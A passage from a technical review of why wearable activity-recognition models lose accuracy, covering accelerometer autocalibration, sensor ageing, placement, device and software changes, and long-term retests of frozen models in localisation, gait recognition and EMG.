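van Hees, Fang and colleagues (2014), in *Autocalibration of accelerometer data for free-living physical activity assessment*, obtained the same information from ordinary wear. Their method, called autocalibration, relies on the many moments when a wrist happens to be still. It works as follows:

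1. A program cuts the recording into ten-second windows and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each axis, along with the mean temperature.
2. It keeps only the windows in which the standard deviation is below 13 mg on all three axes. The sensor's own noise is about 10 mg, so these windows contain almost no movement.
3. It treats the three means from each window as a point in space. With a perfect sensor, all the points would lie on a sphere with a radius of 1 g. Offsets move the centre of the sphere, and unequal gains stretch it into an ellipsoid.
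4. It searches for the three offset corrections and three gain corrections that bring the points closest to the sphere. It starts by assuming a perfect sensor, improves the values in up to 1,000 rounds, and gives less weight to points far from the sphere, since the wrist may not have been still.
5. In a second version, it adds a temperature correction for each axis, which makes nine values in all.

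The correction reverses the sensor equation. For each axis, the corrected value is:

*s′* = *a* · *v* + *d* + *m* · (*T* − *T*₀)

Without the temperature term, *a* is 1/*k* and *d* is −*b*/*k*.

The wrist must rest in varied positions for this to work. If a watch always lay face up and read 1.05 g, either an offset of 0.05 g or a gain of 1.05 would explain the reading equally well. Van Hees and colleagues therefore required each axis to have at least one still reading above 300 mg and one below −300 mg. The program began with three days of data and added 12 hours at a time until the average error fell below 10 mg or the recording ended. It discarded the correction if it made the error larger.

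The method was tested on recordings from four countries, each about a week long and all made with the same brand of wrist accelerometer. The table shows how far, on average, the total acceleration in still windows was from 1 g.

| Cohort | People | Before correction | Offset and gain corrected | Temperature also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 921 | 25.7 mg | 7.4 mg | 4.9 mg |
| Kuwait | 120 | 16.6 mg | 3.0 mg | 2.5 mg |
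| Cameroon | 311 | 47.3 mg | 3.0 mg | 2.7 mg |
| Brazil | 200 | 76.7 mg | 8.0 mg | 5.3 mg |

The offset and gain corrections raised the share of recordings with an error below 10 mg from 6.1% to 94.4%. These errors were calculated from the same still windows the program used to find the corrections, so they show how well the corrected data fits gravity, not how accurate the sensor is during vigorous movement.

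The offset accounted for most of the error. In 20 of the Brazilian recordings, correcting only the offsets reduced the error from 65.0 to 12.4 mg, while correcting only the gains reduced it to 51.8 mg. Adding the temperature correction did not improve the results by a statistically significant amount on average, but it can matter at particular times. For the UK devices, a 5 °C change shifted one axis by 19.6 mg.

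Most of the devices in the UK and Brazil were older than those in Kuwait and Cameroon. Van Hees and colleagues suggest that newer devices may have less calibration error, but they caution that conditions in the four studies weren't standardised. Error before correction also didn't consistently rise with age, since Cameroon's newer devices had nearly twice the error of the UK's older ones. It isn't possible to tell from these data how much error comes from ageing, because no one measured the same devices when they were new.

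### Which errors reach the model

The same sensor error can greatly affect one feature and barely affect another. Van Hees and colleagues calculated two common measures of physical activity before and after correction. The first, ENMO, subtracts 1 g from the total acceleration and sets any negative result to zero. The second applies a band-pass filter to each axis, keeping only changes between 0.5 and 15 cycles per second, and then calculates the total.

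In Brazil, the correction halved average ENMO, from 80.6 to 39.7 mg, but changed the filtered measure only from 138.5 to 138.2 mg. The filter removes parts of the signal that are constant or change very slowly, including the offset and most temperature effects. ENMO keeps them, so a watch lying on a table and reading 1.05 g appears to record 50 mg of activity.

The effect on ENMO was proportionally greatest when people were least active. In the Brazilian cohort, the level that ENMO exceeded 95% of the time fell by 86%, from 33.6 to 4.6 mg. The level it exceeded only during the 30 most active minutes of the day fell by 19%, from 183.4 to 147.7 mg. An uncorrected offset is therefore more likely to make a model confuse lying with sitting than walking with running.

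The sensor equation gives the same result for the features in many activity recognition models. If temperature is constant and the noise averages zero, then:

mean of *v* = *k* · (mean of *s*) + *b*

variance of *v* = *k*² · (variance of *s*) + (variance of *e*)

A constant offset in an accelerometer's readings changes their mean, which a model may use to estimate the tilt of the arm, but does not change their variance. A 1% gain error changes the variance by about 2%. A developer could remove the offset by filtering out the constant part of the signal, but this would also remove gravity, which carries the information about tilt. Filtering would therefore suit a step counter better than a posture classifier.

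A neural network that uses the raw signal receives every term in the equation, although training can make it less sensitive to some of them. *Bio-Inspired Self-Supervised Learning for Wrist-worn Accelerometer Data* (2026) tested an activity recognition model with artificial noise, but not with offsets. The model's F1 score, averaged over the activities, stayed broadly stable at three times the typical noise level and fell substantially only at nine times that level.

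Developers often add artificial noise to training data, a technique called jittering, to prepare a model for imperfect sensors. *Physically Plausible Data Augmentations for Wearable IMU-based Human Activity Recognition* (2025) points out that jittering leaves out the constant offset, which is common in consumer devices. Its method simulates noise and offset for each sensor, so the training data covers a range of offsets.

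### How calibration changes classification accuracy

Grammenos, Mascolo and Crowcroft (2018), in *You are Sensing, but are you Biased?*, measured how much calibration helps a classifier. They used existing recordings of nine people walking, climbing and descending stairs, sitting and cycling with eight phones in a waist pouch. The phones were of four models, so the same movement produced slightly different signals on each.

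Their method also finds moments when the sensor is still and fits the readings to gravity, but it uses a full matrix to correct axes that aren't perpendicular. It then smooths noise with a moving average. For comparison, they applied a simple Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that estimates a changing quantity from noisy readings. They trained classifiers to distinguish two similar activities at a time. Some were neural networks, and one was a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler method that separates two groups by the widest possible gap. The table shows the approximate gain in accuracy over uncalibrated data, in percentage points.

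| Activities | Calibration, neural networks | Calibration, SVM | Kalman filter, neural networks | Kalman filter, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or climbing stairs | 2–5 | 9 | 0.5–3 | 1 |
| Walking or descending stairs | 2–5 | 8 | 1–2.5 | 0.5 |
| Climbing or descending stairs | 5–10 | 9 | 1–4 | 2 |
| Walking or cycling | 3–8 | 12 | 2–4.5 | 2 |

In the best case for the neural networks, accuracy at telling climbing from descending rose from about 85% to about 94%. Grammenos and colleagues explain that the Kalman filter helped less because it smoothed the noise but left each phone's offset in place. This suggests that most of the benefit came from removing systematic differences between phones, not from smoothing.

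These gains are a rough upper limit on what calibration might do for a current model. Each classifier only had to distinguish two activities, which the researchers picked because their signals were similar, and the phones dated from 2011 and 2012. The experiment also compared different devices over a short period, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy one phone would lose as its sensor aged.

### How stable small accelerometers are over time

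Langford, who also worked on the 2014 study, returned to the question with newer data in *Validation and optimisation of wearable accelerometer data pre-processing* (Langford, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The researchers autocalibrated 33 successive 15-day recordings that Langford had made on two wrist devices. The standard deviation between the devices was 19.5 mg for the gain corrections and 31.5 mg for the offset corrections, compared with 1.0 and 2.1 mg within each device. They conclude that the calibration of these sensors is "static over time".

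The recordings total about 16 months of wear but cover only two devices and one wearer, and the research team includes staff of the company that makes the devices. Other measurements suggest that somewhat larger changes are possible. Giermann and colleagues left ten cheap chips at rest at a constant temperature for two months. Extrapolated to a year, the changes in the readings were up to 4 mg on two axes and 10 mg on the third. They warn that such extrapolations mean little, because the changes are random and often reverse.

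Łuczak and colleagues recalibrated an accelerometer after 24 and 48 hours of continuous operation and calculated a maximum error of about 7 mg from the changes they found. The largest change, about 3 millivolts, was close to the 2.7-millivolt accuracy specified for their recording instrument, although they expected the instrument to be more accurate in their setup. They also cite an ageing error of up to 15 mg over 4.5 years, which Zams, Łuczak and Bagiński (2019) reported in *Selected Aging Effects in Triaxial MEMS Accelerometers* after testing only two chips of each of two models.

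The direction of the axes can change too. For *Long-term Stability of Alignment of Biaxial Microelectromechanical System Accelerometers*, Łuczak and colleagues kept accelerometers in laboratory rooms from 2003 to 2024. The alignment changed considerably, partly because the circuit boards had moved slightly in their mountings, but no misalignment exceeded 0.6 degrees. On a level axis, a misalignment of that size causes an error of about 10 mg.

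None of these studies followed many watches through years of sweat, knocks and charging. Judging by the available figures, an accelerometer's offset typically changes by several mg to perhaps 15 mg over a few years, while the offsets of two devices of the same model can differ by 30 mg or more. For a frozen model that is sensitive to offsets, replacing the device may therefore matter more than sensor ageing.

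The UK Biobank, a health study of half a million people, relied on this stability. In *Large Scale Population Assessment of Physical Activity Using Wrist Worn Accelerometers*, Doherty, Jackson and colleagues (2017) applied autocalibration to 103,712 recordings and reduced the average error in still periods from 81.8 to 2.6 mg. About 3% of participants hadn't rested their wrists in enough different positions for autocalibration to work. For them, the researchers used the corrections from the same device's previous or next wearer, which makes sense only if a device's errors barely change within a few weeks.

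*Unit-specific calibration of Actigraph accelerometers in a mechanical setup* (2008) found that correcting each device individually had little effect on recordings from children's daily lives, because the differences between devices were small compared with the variation in the children's activity. The effect of the corrections increased slightly with the age of the devices.

### What a check against gravity can show

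When the signals from a watch change, the windows in which the watch was still can help a developer tell whether the sensor is at fault. If the total acceleration is 0.95 g in every position, the gain has probably fallen. If an axis reads 1.05 g pointing up and −0.95 g pointing down, it has an offset. If the total remains 1 g in every position, the offsets and gains are probably fine, and the cause is more likely to be the wearer or how they wear the watch.

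This check needs no labels and no help from the wearer. The method of Grammenos and colleagues repeats it every hour and recalibrates the phone when the total is too far from 1 g. Gravity varies slightly from place to place, but the largest difference between the four countries in the 2014 study was 3.3 mg, much less than the typical error before correction.

Checking for a total of 1 g in still windows can't detect placement shift, because turning the whole sensor on the wrist doesn't change the total. Placement shift therefore needs a different correction. The check also can't detect an error that appears only at high accelerations. A gyroscope should read zero at rest, so still windows reveal its offset but not its gain. Grammenos and colleagues estimated the gain by comparing the rotation the gyroscope measured between two still positions with the change in tilt measured by the calibrated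 accelerometer.

The check doesn't work during movement, because the true acceleration is unknown. *Robust Extended Kalman Filter for Land Navigation Using Massive Array of MEMS IMUs* (2026) notes that without an outside reference such as satellite positioning, a slowly changing offset is hard to distinguish from slow movement of the vehicle. The same ambiguity applies to a watch on a slowly moving arm.

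An accelerometer at rest should read 1 g, so a reading of 1.05 g is wrong. Changes in behaviour can't be checked this way, because no physical constant determines how far an arm should swing during a walk. A developer can see that new signals differ from older ones, but needs the true labels to tell whether the wearer is walking more gently or doing something else.

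## What changes between training and later use: wearer, placement, device and software

After release, a frozen model's input can change for four reasons. The wearer may move differently, the device may sit differently on the body, a new device may replace the old one, or new software may process the readings differently. These changes often coincide. Someone who buys a new watch may also fasten it differently, and the watch probably comes with newer software. To measure how much one change reduces the model's performance, an experiment has to hold the others fixed.

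### Separating the causes

Khaked, Oishi and colleagues (2025) recorded the same movements with five sensors at once for *In Shift and In Variance*. Sixteen people aged 21 to 74 wore an Empatica wristband (sampling at 64 Hz) and an upright Bluesense sensor (100 Hz) on each wrist, plus another Bluesense on the right wrist at 45 degrees to the upright one. They walked on a treadmill for ten minutes at 3.2 to 6.4 km/h and spent about 20 minutes making a salad. The researchers trained three neural networks to detect walking from two seconds of accelerometer data.

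For each comparison, the researchers trained two versions of a network, one on data from the sensor used for testing and the other on data from a sensor that differed in one respect. They tested both versions on the same recordings, so a lower score couldn't come from a harder test. The training data never included the test person. When the training and test sensors matched, the average F1 score was about 0.86.

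| Difference | Training sensor | Test sensor | Effect on F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Bluesense, upright | Bluesense, at 45 degrees | Falls below 0.80 for one network and below 0.75 for two |
| Orientation | Bluesense, at 45 degrees | Bluesense, upright | Stays above 0.81 |
| Position | Empatica, other wrist | Empatica | Falls by 0.12 |
| Position | Bluesense, other wrist | Bluesense | Falls by 0.45 |
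| Device | Bluesense | Empatica | Falls by 0.35 |
| Device | Empatica | Bluesense | Falls by 0.17 |

Khaked and colleagues rank a change of device as the most damaging change, and it caused a statistically significant loss in nearly every comparison. But the largest single loss came from swapping wrists with the Bluesense sensors, which left an F1 score of about 0.41. The reported losses average about 0.29 for position and 0.26 for device, so the ranking is not clear-cut. The wrists and movements were the same for both brands, and the paper doesn't identify which property of the Bluesense sensors made the loss from swapping wrists so much larger than with the other brand. The device comparison also includes a small difference in placement, because two devices can't occupy the same spot on a wrist.

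The researchers also measured how far the walking signals had shifted, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a number that grows as two sets of data become less alike. F1 scores generally fell as MMD rose, but changes of device did not fit this pattern. Moving from Bluesense to Empatica lowered the F1 score twice as much as the reverse, yet it raised MMD by less. The size of the shift is therefore only a rough guide to the loss of accuracy.

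### The wearer

People's movements change with age, injury, fitness and what their hands are doing. Khaked and colleagues didn't tell participants how to walk, and three of the 16 held the treadmill's support rails. A hand on a rail doesn't swing, so the wrist signal loses most of the regular pattern that marks walking. In the comparison of left and right Empatica wristbands, F1 scores for these three were about 0.4, which the paper equates with random guessing. When one of them was the test person, the training data included the other two and 13 people who walked with their hands free.

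The same thing can happen to one wearer over time, for instance when a parent starts pushing a pram. As with the limp described earlier, this is real drift if the new walking signals resemble those that used to come from another activity, such as standing. Recalibrating the sensor would not help, because its readings are correct.

Differences between people can also outweigh a difference in placement. For three other participants, the networks did better when trained on data from the opposite wrist, because these participants' signals happened to be closer to that data.

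Khaked and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jimale and Mohd Noor trained models on adults aged 19 to 48 and tested them on elderly people. Performance fell by an average of 9.75% for conventional models and 12% for convolutional networks. The experiment compared two groups of people, so it gives only a rough idea of how decades of ageing might affect a model's accuracy for one person.

### Placement

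A device can turn on the body or slide along it. Turning changes how much of gravity each axis measures, even when the wearer is still. For example, an axis that reads 1 g will read 0.71 g after a 45-degree turn.

Moving a watch to the other wrist can reverse an axis. For example, an axis that runs from the centre of the watch face towards 3 o'clock points towards the hand on the left wrist, and reads −1 g when the arm hangs down. On the right wrist it points towards the elbow, so a hanging arm reads +1 g, the same as a raised arm on the left wrist. Because the same reading now indicates a different posture, this placement shift causes real drift.

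Sliding changes the sensor's distance from the joint. When a forearm swings about the elbow at an angular speed *ω*, a sensor at distance *r* from the elbow undergoes an acceleration towards the elbow of:

*a* = *ω*² · *r*

At 3 radians per second, the centripetal acceleration is 0.23 g for a sensor 25 cm from the elbow and 0.18 g for one 20 cm away. The difference of about 0.05 g is similar to the fall that raised the error from 2.3% to 8.0% in the earlier example of walking and running. Sliding the sensor along the arm, unlike turning it, has little effect while the arm is still.

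A gyroscope is less sensitive to sliding, because every point on a rigid forearm turns at the same rate. Banos, Toth and colleagues (2014) explain this in *Dealing with the Effects of Sensor Displacement in Wearable Activity Recognition*, but add that gyroscopes are of little use for recognising sedentary activities, which involve almost no rotation.

Banos and colleagues tested the effect of placement with REALDISP, a dataset of 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises while each wearing nine IMUs. In one session, an instructor attached all nine in the ideal positions. In another, participants attached three themselves without guidance on exact placement. For three participants, the instructor also deliberately misplaced between four and seven sensors.

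The best single-sensor classifier was over 90% accurate on ten activities when the sensors were in their ideal positions. When wearers placed the sensors themselves, its accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points if its only features were the mean readings, and by about 25 points if it also used the standard deviation, the maximum, the minimum and how often the signal crossed its mean. The larger drop with the mean alone is unsurprising, because the mean is the feature that depends most directly on tilt. No single-sensor classifier exceeded 65% accuracy after self-placement, and none reached 50% when the instructor misplaced the sensors.

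These losses probably overstate the effect of placement. Banos and colleagues randomly split the windows from the ideal positions, so training and test data came from the same sessions. The self-placed data came from a separate session, in which people may also have done the exercises a little differently.

Khaked and colleagues later used the lower-arm sensors from REALDISP to train neural networks. They kept ideally placed sensors as the test data and compared two kinds of training data:

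| Training data | Right arm, F1 score | Left arm, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal placement | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Self-placement | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Some participants wore the sensor upside down, and some put it on the forearm instead of the wrist. Models performed worst when trained on data from ideal placement and tested on data from self-placement, the most realistic combination for a product developed in a laboratory.

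The loss of accuracy from sensor rotation alone varies widely. In a 2023 study cited by Khaked and colleagues, mathematically rotating the test data from six datasets by 45 degrees reduced accuracy by 2% to 11%. In an earlier study that applied random rotations, accuracy fell by 30% on some datasets and not at all on others. The task may explain part of the variation. Rotating a watch changes the apparent tilt of the arm but not the rhythm of walking, so it should affect a model that separates sitting from standing more than one that detects walking.

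Larger changes in sensor position remain a problem for recent models. In *Chorus*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise six activities from sensors in trouser pockets. It was 47.1% accurate on data from the wrist, 30.2% on the upper arm and 30.0% on the belt. Random guessing would be about 17% accurate if the activities were equally common. By a measure based on MMD, the belt signals differed from the pocket signals nearly twice as much as the upper-arm signals did, but the model's accuracy was almost the same on both.

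### The device

Two devices on the same body part can record the same movement differently. Their sensors differ in offset and gain, as the previous section described, and may also differ in resolution, sampling rate and how steady that rate is. *Smart Devices are Different* (2015), an early systematic study of these differences, covered 36 phones, watches and tablets of 13 models from four manufacturers. It found that the differences significantly impaired activity recognition, by an amount that varied with the device and the recognition method.

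The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heterogeneity Activity Recognition* (2015) describes a study with two parts. In one, devices lay still in six orientations, which exposes errors in how they measure gravity. In the other, nine people carried eight phones and four watches while sitting, standing, walking, cycling and using stairs. Each device sampled as fast as it could.

A phone's processor handles sensor readings alongside other tasks, and *Using Deep Data Augmentation Training to Address Software and Hardware Heterogeneities* (2018) notes that a heavy computational load can make the sampling rate fluctuate.

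If a new device samples at a different rate and the software doesn't convert it, movements appear faster or slower than they are. Suppose a model was trained on two-second windows of 200 readings, recorded at 100 Hz, but a new device records at 50 Hz. Without conversion, 200 readings now cover four seconds, so a person walking at 1.8 steps per second appears to take 3.6, a higher step rate than most people reach when running. This is real drift, because a rhythm that used to indicate very fast running now comes from walking.

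Converting the rate solves this problem but can't restore missing detail. A 64 Hz recording captures only frequencies up to 32 Hz, so stretching it to 100 Hz adds readings without adding information. Khaked and colleagues suggest this is why moving from the 100 Hz device to the 64 Hz one reduced performance more than the reverse. Their networks may have learned to rely on frequencies that the slower device never recorded. But human movement mostly stays below 20 Hz, so those frequencies probably contained more vibration or sensor noise than movement. They also suggest, but did not test, that the networks for the faster sensor overfitted because a higher rate means a larger input.

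*Enhancing Causal Estimation through Unlabeled Offline Data* (2022) used the 2015 recordings to compare three phone models, training a separate network on each phone model's data. The phones were carried together in a tight pouch at the waist, so they moved in the same way. The table shows the average probability each network gave to the correct activity two seconds after the wearer changed activity.

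| Phone tested | Network for Nexus 4 | Network for Galaxy S3 | Network for Galaxy S3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus 4 | 76% | 71% | 40% |
| Galaxy S3 | 70% | 71% | 44% |
| Galaxy S3 mini | 58% | 56% | 52% |

Swapping the networks trained on Nexus 4 and S3 data between those two phones made little difference to performance. The network trained on S3 mini data performed badly on both of the other phones, but the S3 mini performed slightly better with their networks than with its own. A mismatch between devices can't explain this improvement, so the S3 mini data was probably less useful for training. How much performance drops when an owner changes phones therefore depends on which phone supplied the training data.

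These phones are more than a decade old, but differences between devices still cause problems. *HALO* (2026), which presents a motion foundation model, describes these differences as one of two basic obstacles to general-purpose activity recognition. The datasets in its benchmark have sampling rates from 20 to 100 Hz, so a four-second window can hold from 80 to 400 readings per axis.

### Software

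Software can change a model's input even when the wearer, the strap and the sensor stay the same. The operating system controls when readings arrive, and on many devices an algorithm turns them into summaries, such as a sleep score, before other programs can use them.

Installing an unrelated app can change how often a model receives sensor readings. *SocialPulse* (2026), a smartwatch system that detects social interactions, received some readings at a higher rate than expected. A plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that apps on Google's Wear OS share each sensor. If one app requests 10 readings a second and another requests 20, the sensor supplies 20 to both.

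Changes in processed data are harder to trace. For example, Hassan Dawood, a research fellow at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, exported daily heart rate variability (HRV) values from one Apple Watch on 5 September 2020 and again on 15 April 2021. HRV is how much the time between heartbeats varies, in milliseconds. The two exports had 640 days in common, starting in December 2018, and should have been identical for those days.

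JP Onnela, a biostatistician at Harvard, compared the two exports in a post on the website of Beiwe, an open-source platform for collecting data from phones and wearables. The mean was 52 ms in the first export and 55 ms in the second, but the variance fell from 1,240 to 572, or from about 35 to 24 ms in standard deviation. The correlation between the two exports was only 0.67, where identical data would give 1.

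Onnela presented the discrepancy as an example of how manufacturers' algorithms change over time. AppleInsider's *Apple Watch 'black box' algorithms unreliable for medical research* (2021) reports that Apple disputed this, saying it doesn't apply algorithm changes to past data. The company had no explanation for the discrepancy but suggested that third-party export apps might cause such problems, and Dawood had used one.

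The published figures are consistent with a change in either the export app or Apple's algorithm. The daily values would vary less around a similar mean if the app had begun to average more readings into each one, or if Apple had added a smoothing step to its algorithm. The data also came from a single watch, so it isn't possible to tell how common such discrepancies are.

The change affects a model that uses these values in the same way, whoever caused it. Suppose a model labels any day with an HRV below 25 ms as poor recovery. If the daily values follow a lognormal distribution, the model would label about 19% of days this way in the first export and 5% in the second. Both exports cover the same days, so the wearer's recovery can't have changed. This is real drift, because a given HRV value now corresponds to a different state of the body.

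A developer who keeps raw readings can process old and new data with the same version of the software. This is usually impossible with processed values, and if past values can change, the developer may not even be able to reproduce the original training data. Onnela therefore recommends that researchers work with raw data. Access to raw data varies. For example, Apple's *Sensor & Usage Data & Privacy* states that research apps may receive more detailed sensor data than other apps.

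People in the same study may also have different software versions. The sleep researcher Olivia Walch notes in 9to5Mac's *Researchers say Apple Watch data could be unreliable for health studies* that a finding about how people's sleep changed might hold only for one version of a wearable's software.

A more recent change is well documented. Momentum (2026), a company that develops health software, reports that Apple's iOS 27 added a second measure of HRV, called RMSSD. Since 2017, apps using Apple's health data had received only SDNN, the standard deviation of the intervals between beats. RMSSD is instead based on the differences between neighbouring intervals:

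RMSSD = √(mean of (*Iₖ*₊₁ − *Iₖ*)²)

Here *Iₖ* is the *k*th interval. If five intervals rise from 800 to 880 ms in steps of 20 ms, SDNN is about 28 ms and RMSSD is 20 ms. If they alternate between 800 and 880 ms, starting at 800, SDNN is about 39 ms but RMSSD is 80 ms. Apple added the new measure under a separate name, so models that use SDNN are unaffected as long as no app mixes the two.

Some features now combine several processed values. Apple (2026) announced Health Age, which compares a user's health metrics with their actual age. Its inputs can include sleep, resting heart rate, heart rate variability and estimated VO2 max, a measure of aerobic fitness. A change to the algorithm that calculates any of these could alter a person's Health Age even if their health stayed the same.

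### Sudden, slow and recurring changes

Each of the four causes can produce drift with different timing. The slow changes below include both incremental and gradual drift.

| Cause | Sudden | Slow | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer | An injury changes the gait | Walking slows with age | A parent pushes a pram at weekends |
| Placement | The watch moves to the other wrist | A strap stretches and lets the watch slip | A winter coat pushes the watch up the arm |
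| Device | A new watch replaces the old one | The sensor's offset changes with age | The wearer alternates between two watches |
| Software | An update changes an algorithm | An update reaches users over several weeks | A demanding app slows the sampling during workouts |

When an update reaches users over several weeks, each wearer's data changes suddenly on the day their device updates, while the combined data from all users shifts gradually as more devices update. Average accuracy across all users could therefore hide a large drop for the first people to update.

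Most of the experiments above compared different conditions rather than different dates, so they show how much a change can lower accuracy but not how often such changes happen in normal use. If wearing a watch on the other wrist lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, average accuracy falls by one point for a person who does so one day in 30 and by the full 30 points for a person who switches permanently.

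## How much accuracy unchanged models lose over days, months and years

The usual case for updating a wearable model has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The signals from a wearer's device change with time.
2. A frozen model fits only the kind of signals it learned from.
3. A frozen model's accuracy therefore falls with time.

An unchanged model doesn't always lose accuracy over time. The signals may not change much, the training data may already cover the change, or the change may not affect the model's decisions. Losing accuracy over time can mean that a model is less accurate later than on its first day, or that it keeps getting worse. It keeps getting worse only if the changes add up instead of fluctuating around a stable average. A model that loses four percentage points overnight and nothing afterwards needs a single adjustment, while one that loses four points every day needs constant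 maintenance.

### A magnetic map after 34 months

The models that Platte and colleagues retested after 34 months estimate a person's position inside a former silver mine in Germany. The earth's magnetic field there is about 50 microteslas, and ore in the rock distorts it by up to about 1.2 microteslas. A phone's magnetometer therefore records a slightly different pattern in each stretch of tunnel. The task is hard because the magnetometer's error can reach 0.45 microteslas.

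Two people walked the tunnels with three phones in a shared bracket. Markers stood about 25 metres apart, and most of the 95 labels combined a marker with a walking direction. The models were LSTMs, neural networks that process a sequence one step at a time. The researchers scored them by precision, the share of windows assigned to a label that belonged to it, averaged over all labels. A label the model never output scored zero.

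They trained 112 versions of the network in three ways, each with a different kind of test data from the same period:

| Test data | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Windows drawn at random from the same recordings as the training data | 0.992 |
| A phone absent from the training data | 0.797 |
| A person and a phone absent from the training data | 0.532 |

Overlapping windows inflate the figure of 0.992. If each window holds *L* readings and starts *s* readings after the one before it, neighbouring windows share this fraction of their readings:

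shared fraction = (*L* − *s*) / *L*

When each 700-reading window starts one reading after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 699 readings. A random split then puts a near-copy of almost every test window into the training data. The network can score well by matching test windows to these near-copies, without learning anything about the tunnel that would hold on another walk. In matched comparisons, increasing the step between windows from 2 to 100 readings lowered precision in the random split by a median of 0.256, partly because there were fewer windows to train on.

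Test windows from a new phone cannot share readings with the training data. But the phones were carried together in one bracket, so the new phone probably recorded the same walks as the others, and 0.797 may still be too high for a new phone on a new day.

Results on the random split also did not reliably predict which model would work best on a new phone or a new person. Adding the phone's tilt and heading to the network's three magnetic inputs raised precision by a median of 0.167 in the random split, but lowered it by 0.087 on a new phone and by 0.049 on a new person. The way someone holds a phone probably helps the network identify a particular recording more than a particular place.

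For the later test, one person returned with an iPhone 16 Pro, a phone released after the training data was collected. Only part of the mine was accessible, so the test covered 42 of the 95 labels. The original markers were gone, so the researchers reconstructed their positions from planning documents and landmarks. Two walks produced about 20 minutes of data.

The networks that used only the three magnetic axes did best, but their median precision still fell by 47 percentage points, from 0.656 in the original test on a new person to 0.187 on the later recordings. The table shows how much smaller the fall is when the later recordings are scored differently.

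| Scoring of the later recordings | Median precision | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All 95 labels count | 0.187 | |
| Only the 42 accessible labels count | 0.422 | 23.5 |
| A neighbouring stretch of tunnel also counts as correct | 0.636 | 21.4 |

The first 23.5 points of the loss come from 53 of the 95 labels, whose places nobody could visit. Each of those labels scored zero, which lowers the average from 0.422 over the other 42 labels to 0.187 over all 95. The next 21.4 points may reflect uncertain boundaries. If a reconstructed marker is several metres from the original, a window recorded near it can have the wrong label even when the network is right. That leaves a gap of 2.1 points to the original score.

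A change in the magnetic signals could account for between 2.1 and 23.4 points of the drop. The low figure assumes that misplaced markers caused every confusion between neighbouring stretches. This is unlikely, because random guessing would also produce about half of these confusions, which account for 21.4 points. The low figure also counts neighbouring answers as correct in the later score but not in the earlier one. The high figure is the full drop from 0.656 to 0.422, and assumes that the markers were put back in exactly the right places. Misplaced markers can't explain many of the errors, because the median wrong answer was four stretches away, or roughly 100 metres.

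Even the high figure excludes some errors, because it is limited to accessible places and the networks assigned about 18% of the later windows to inaccessible ones.

The person, phone and date all differed from those in the training data. The difference in person doesn't explain the fall from 0.656, because the same person supplied the recordings for both tests. But the phone changed between the tests, and its magnetometer is among the noisier ones in the study on one axis. The results therefore don't show how much of the fall is due to 34 months of change and how much to the different phone.

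The apparent loss also depends on how the models were first tested. On the accessible labels, the 112 networks trained for the random split had a median precision of 0.333 after 34 months, and those trained without the test person's data had 0.343. Their original scores were 0.992 and 0.532, so the apparent losses are 66 and 19 percentage points, although the later scores are nearly equal. Much of the larger drop comes from an inflated starting score rather than ageing.

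### Gait recognition and the effect of clothing

Gait recognition compares a new recording of someone walking with stored recordings of known people. The stored recordings can go out of date, just as an unchanged model can.

Early camera studies of gait recognition reported severe losses. *The Effect of Time on Gait Recognition Performance* (Matovski, Nixon and colleagues, 2012) describes one in which the share of people recognised correctly fell from 78% to 3% over six months, but the participants had also changed their shoes and clothes. In another study, the share was 100% on the same day and 45% later, and in a third study it was 30% after three months. The last two studies did not control what people wore.

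To isolate the effect of time, Matovski and colleagues filmed 25 people in an indoor tunnel with 12 cameras. Participants wore white overalls over their own clothes in sessions at the start and after one, four and nine months. The lighting, floor and camera positions stayed the same. Software averaged each walker's outline over one walking cycle and looked for the most similar stored images.

After nine months, the system recognised 95% of the recordings correctly, about five percentage points fewer than in same-day tests. This was the best result from repeated splits of the data, not the average, but the results varied little.

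Clothing had a much larger effect. When people changed from overalls to ordinary clothes, recognition fell from about 100% to as low as 30–40%, although the recordings were only minutes apart. Switching between two ordinary outfits caused a smaller drop. A change of clothes can therefore cause a loss that earlier researchers attributed to the passing of months.

The small remaining loss didn't grow steadily. Recordings of the same person were clearly more alike on the same day than a month apart, but about as alike after nine months as after one. Matovski and colleagues suspect that the clothes under the overalls caused some of the difference, because recognition was best between sessions in similar weather.

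These results only partly apply to accelerometers. A new coat directly changes a camera image, but it affects accelerometer data only if it changes how the person moves or shifts the sensor. The outlines also include a person's height and build, which can help recognition even if the walk changes, so the high score after nine months is weaker evidence of a stable gait than it first appears.

Permatasari, Tee and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive 1-dimensional time invariant learning for inertial sensor-based gait authentication*, tested a system that uses accelerometer and gyroscope signals to confirm a claimed identity from the way a person walks. They recorded 144 people in two sessions a month apart, with sensors in pockets, hands and bags. For slow walking with the sensor in the right pocket, the equal error rate across the month was 4.38%. This is the error rate when the system is set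 to wrongly reject the right person as often as it wrongly accepts someone else.

The result suggests that a person's gait stays recognisable for at least a month under favourable conditions. It doesn't show how much accuracy an unchanged model loses, because the method uses unlabelled data to reduce the differences between the two sessions before comparing them. Calculating that loss would also require a same-day error rate for comparison.

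### Muscle signals over days and weeks

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, usually through electrodes on the skin. Powered prostheses use it to predict which movement the user intends. EMG doesn't measure motion, but EMG models classify windows of signal as accelerometer models do, and researchers have retested them on the same people day after day.

Unchanged models can lose accuracy within days. In *Long term stability of surface EMG pattern classification for prosthetic control* (2013), Amsuss, Paredes and colleagues followed five people who made eight hand movements on each of five days. Accuracy fell by 4.1% a day when training and test data came from different days, according to Kyranou, Vijayakumar and Erden's review, *Causes of Performance Degradation in Non-invasive Electromyographic Pattern Recognition* (2018).

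Longer studies suggest that the loss of accuracy slows over time. *Adaptive Lower Limb Pattern Recognition for Multi-Day Control* (Schulte, Prinsen and colleagues, 2022) cites a 12-day experiment in which accuracy fell by up to 10% a day and levelled off after about eight days. By then it was below the minimum needed to control a prosthesis.

Kaufmann, Englehart and Platzner (2010), in *Fluctuating EMG Signals*, recorded one person making ten hand movements in 121 trials over 21 days. They marked the electrode positions so they could put the electrodes back in the same places. They trained five kinds of classifier on the first five trials (recorded over about a day), on the five most recent trials, or on all earlier trials. The table shows the average error.

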